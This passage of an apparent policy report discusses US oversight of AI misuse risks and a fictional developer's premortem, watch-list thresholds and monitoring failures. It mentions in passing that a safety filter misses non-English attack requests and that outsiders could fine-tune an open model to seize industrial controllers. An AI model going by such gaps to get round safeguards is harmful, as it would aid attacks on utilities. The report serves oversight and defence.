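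NTIA illustrated the method with the risk that AI helps someone in the United States build a weapon. One scale measured how much training the builder would still need, and the other how hard the materials were to get. The suggested response was to restrict models if an average person could build the weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, and to do nothing if building it with materials from such a supplier still took a doctorate.

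NTIA meant the grid to explain the process, not to set policy, and it would be misleading if applied to rival states. A model that greatly helps a state's weapons scientists, but not amateurs, falls into the cell that calls for no action. For states, it would be better to measure what the rival still lacks and how long defenders need to protect themselves.

The plan also depended on staff the government did not have. NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and it addressed its recommendations to the federal government as a whole. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a US Code note on CustomsMobile. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open weights and promised more testing of models.

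Part of the scheme survived under other names. CAISI's tests of Chinese open models are close to the evidence-gathering that NTIA wanted. Fortune reported in May 2026 that worries about Anthropic's Mythos had led the administration to consider the kind of oversight it had earlier rejected. According to the Brennan Center, the executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process in which developers submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing, and an "AI security clearinghouse" for developers to work with others on security. But Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, and MacCarthy wrote in August that the testing programme apparently leaves out open-weight models.

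Without published thresholds for acting on CAISI's results, an American developer that publishes weights cannot expect the government to tell it when to worry.

### Marlowe's watch list

Marlowe Labs, the fictional developer of Heron, holds a premortem before launch. The leader asks the committee to imagine that it is December 2027 and Country A has used Heron to stop the pumps at an American water company. Three members blame distillation by Country A. An engineer writes that the filter blocks English requests for attacks on controllers, but that nobody has tested it in other languages. Marlowe runs those tests, finds that the filter misses one request in five, and postpones the launch by two weeks.

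The five members then forecast whether, by 30 June 2027, a stranger will publish a version of Heron Mini that takes control of at least 6 of the 40 test controllers. Marlowe's own engineers got it to 3 after two weeks of training. The answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 60%, and the member who says 60% expects other people to train it for much longer than two weeks. The committee records the median, 20%, along with everyone's own figure, and agrees on what to watch:

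| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Published versions of Heron Mini, which Marlowe tests every month | 6 of 40 controllers in each of two separate tests | Send the manufacturers the attack records within two days and hold back the weights of the next Heron Mini |
| Accounts on hosted Heron | One account with links to Country A's government, or three linked accounts trying to get round the controller filter | Suspend them the same day and tell other laboratories and the two national security centres |
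| Reported attacks and tenders | One confirmed attack on a utility with either model, or two tenders from Country A's army that name Heron Mini | Brief the government and allied emergency teams, pay for more engineers to help utilities, and postpone the next full Heron |

The second test is there to prevent false alarms. If each controller is an independent 7.5% chance for the original Heron Mini (3 in 40), a version that is no better would still reach 6 by luck about 7.6% of the time. Marlowe plans to test 20 versions a month, so it would get one or two false alarms every month. Requiring both tests cuts this to

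20 × 0.076² ≈ 0.12 a month

or about one every nine months. The price is that Marlowe will sometimes miss a version that really is slightly better.

### How monitoring fails

Often no one is responsible for this monitoring. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, drawn from teams ranging from security to product. A group like that can approve a release, but it will not read procurement notices every week. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases, and that separation is a good rule for monitoring too. Marlowe gives its list to the head of security, who has a deputy and can suspend accounts without asking the sales team.

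People also move a threshold once a result reaches it. In April 2027 a hobbyist's version of Heron Mini takes control of 7 controllers in the first test and 6 in the second. Marlowe's sales director, whose customers are waiting for the next Heron Mini, calls the result borderline and proposes raising the threshold to 8. The committee has already agreed that changes apply only from the following quarter, so the old threshold still applies, the manufacturers get the attack records and the customers wait. By then people have downloaded the hobbyist's version 4,000 times, and Marlowe can do nothing about it.

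The commonest mistake is probably to treat silence as safety. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's intelligence service is using a published model, and that such use would become public within a year in only one case out of five. After a year without news, the chance is still

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

For a hosted model whose provider would notice four out of five cases, the same year with no detected misuse would lower the chance of misuse to about 8%. A report of no misuse therefore means little without an estimate of how likely any misuse was to be detected.
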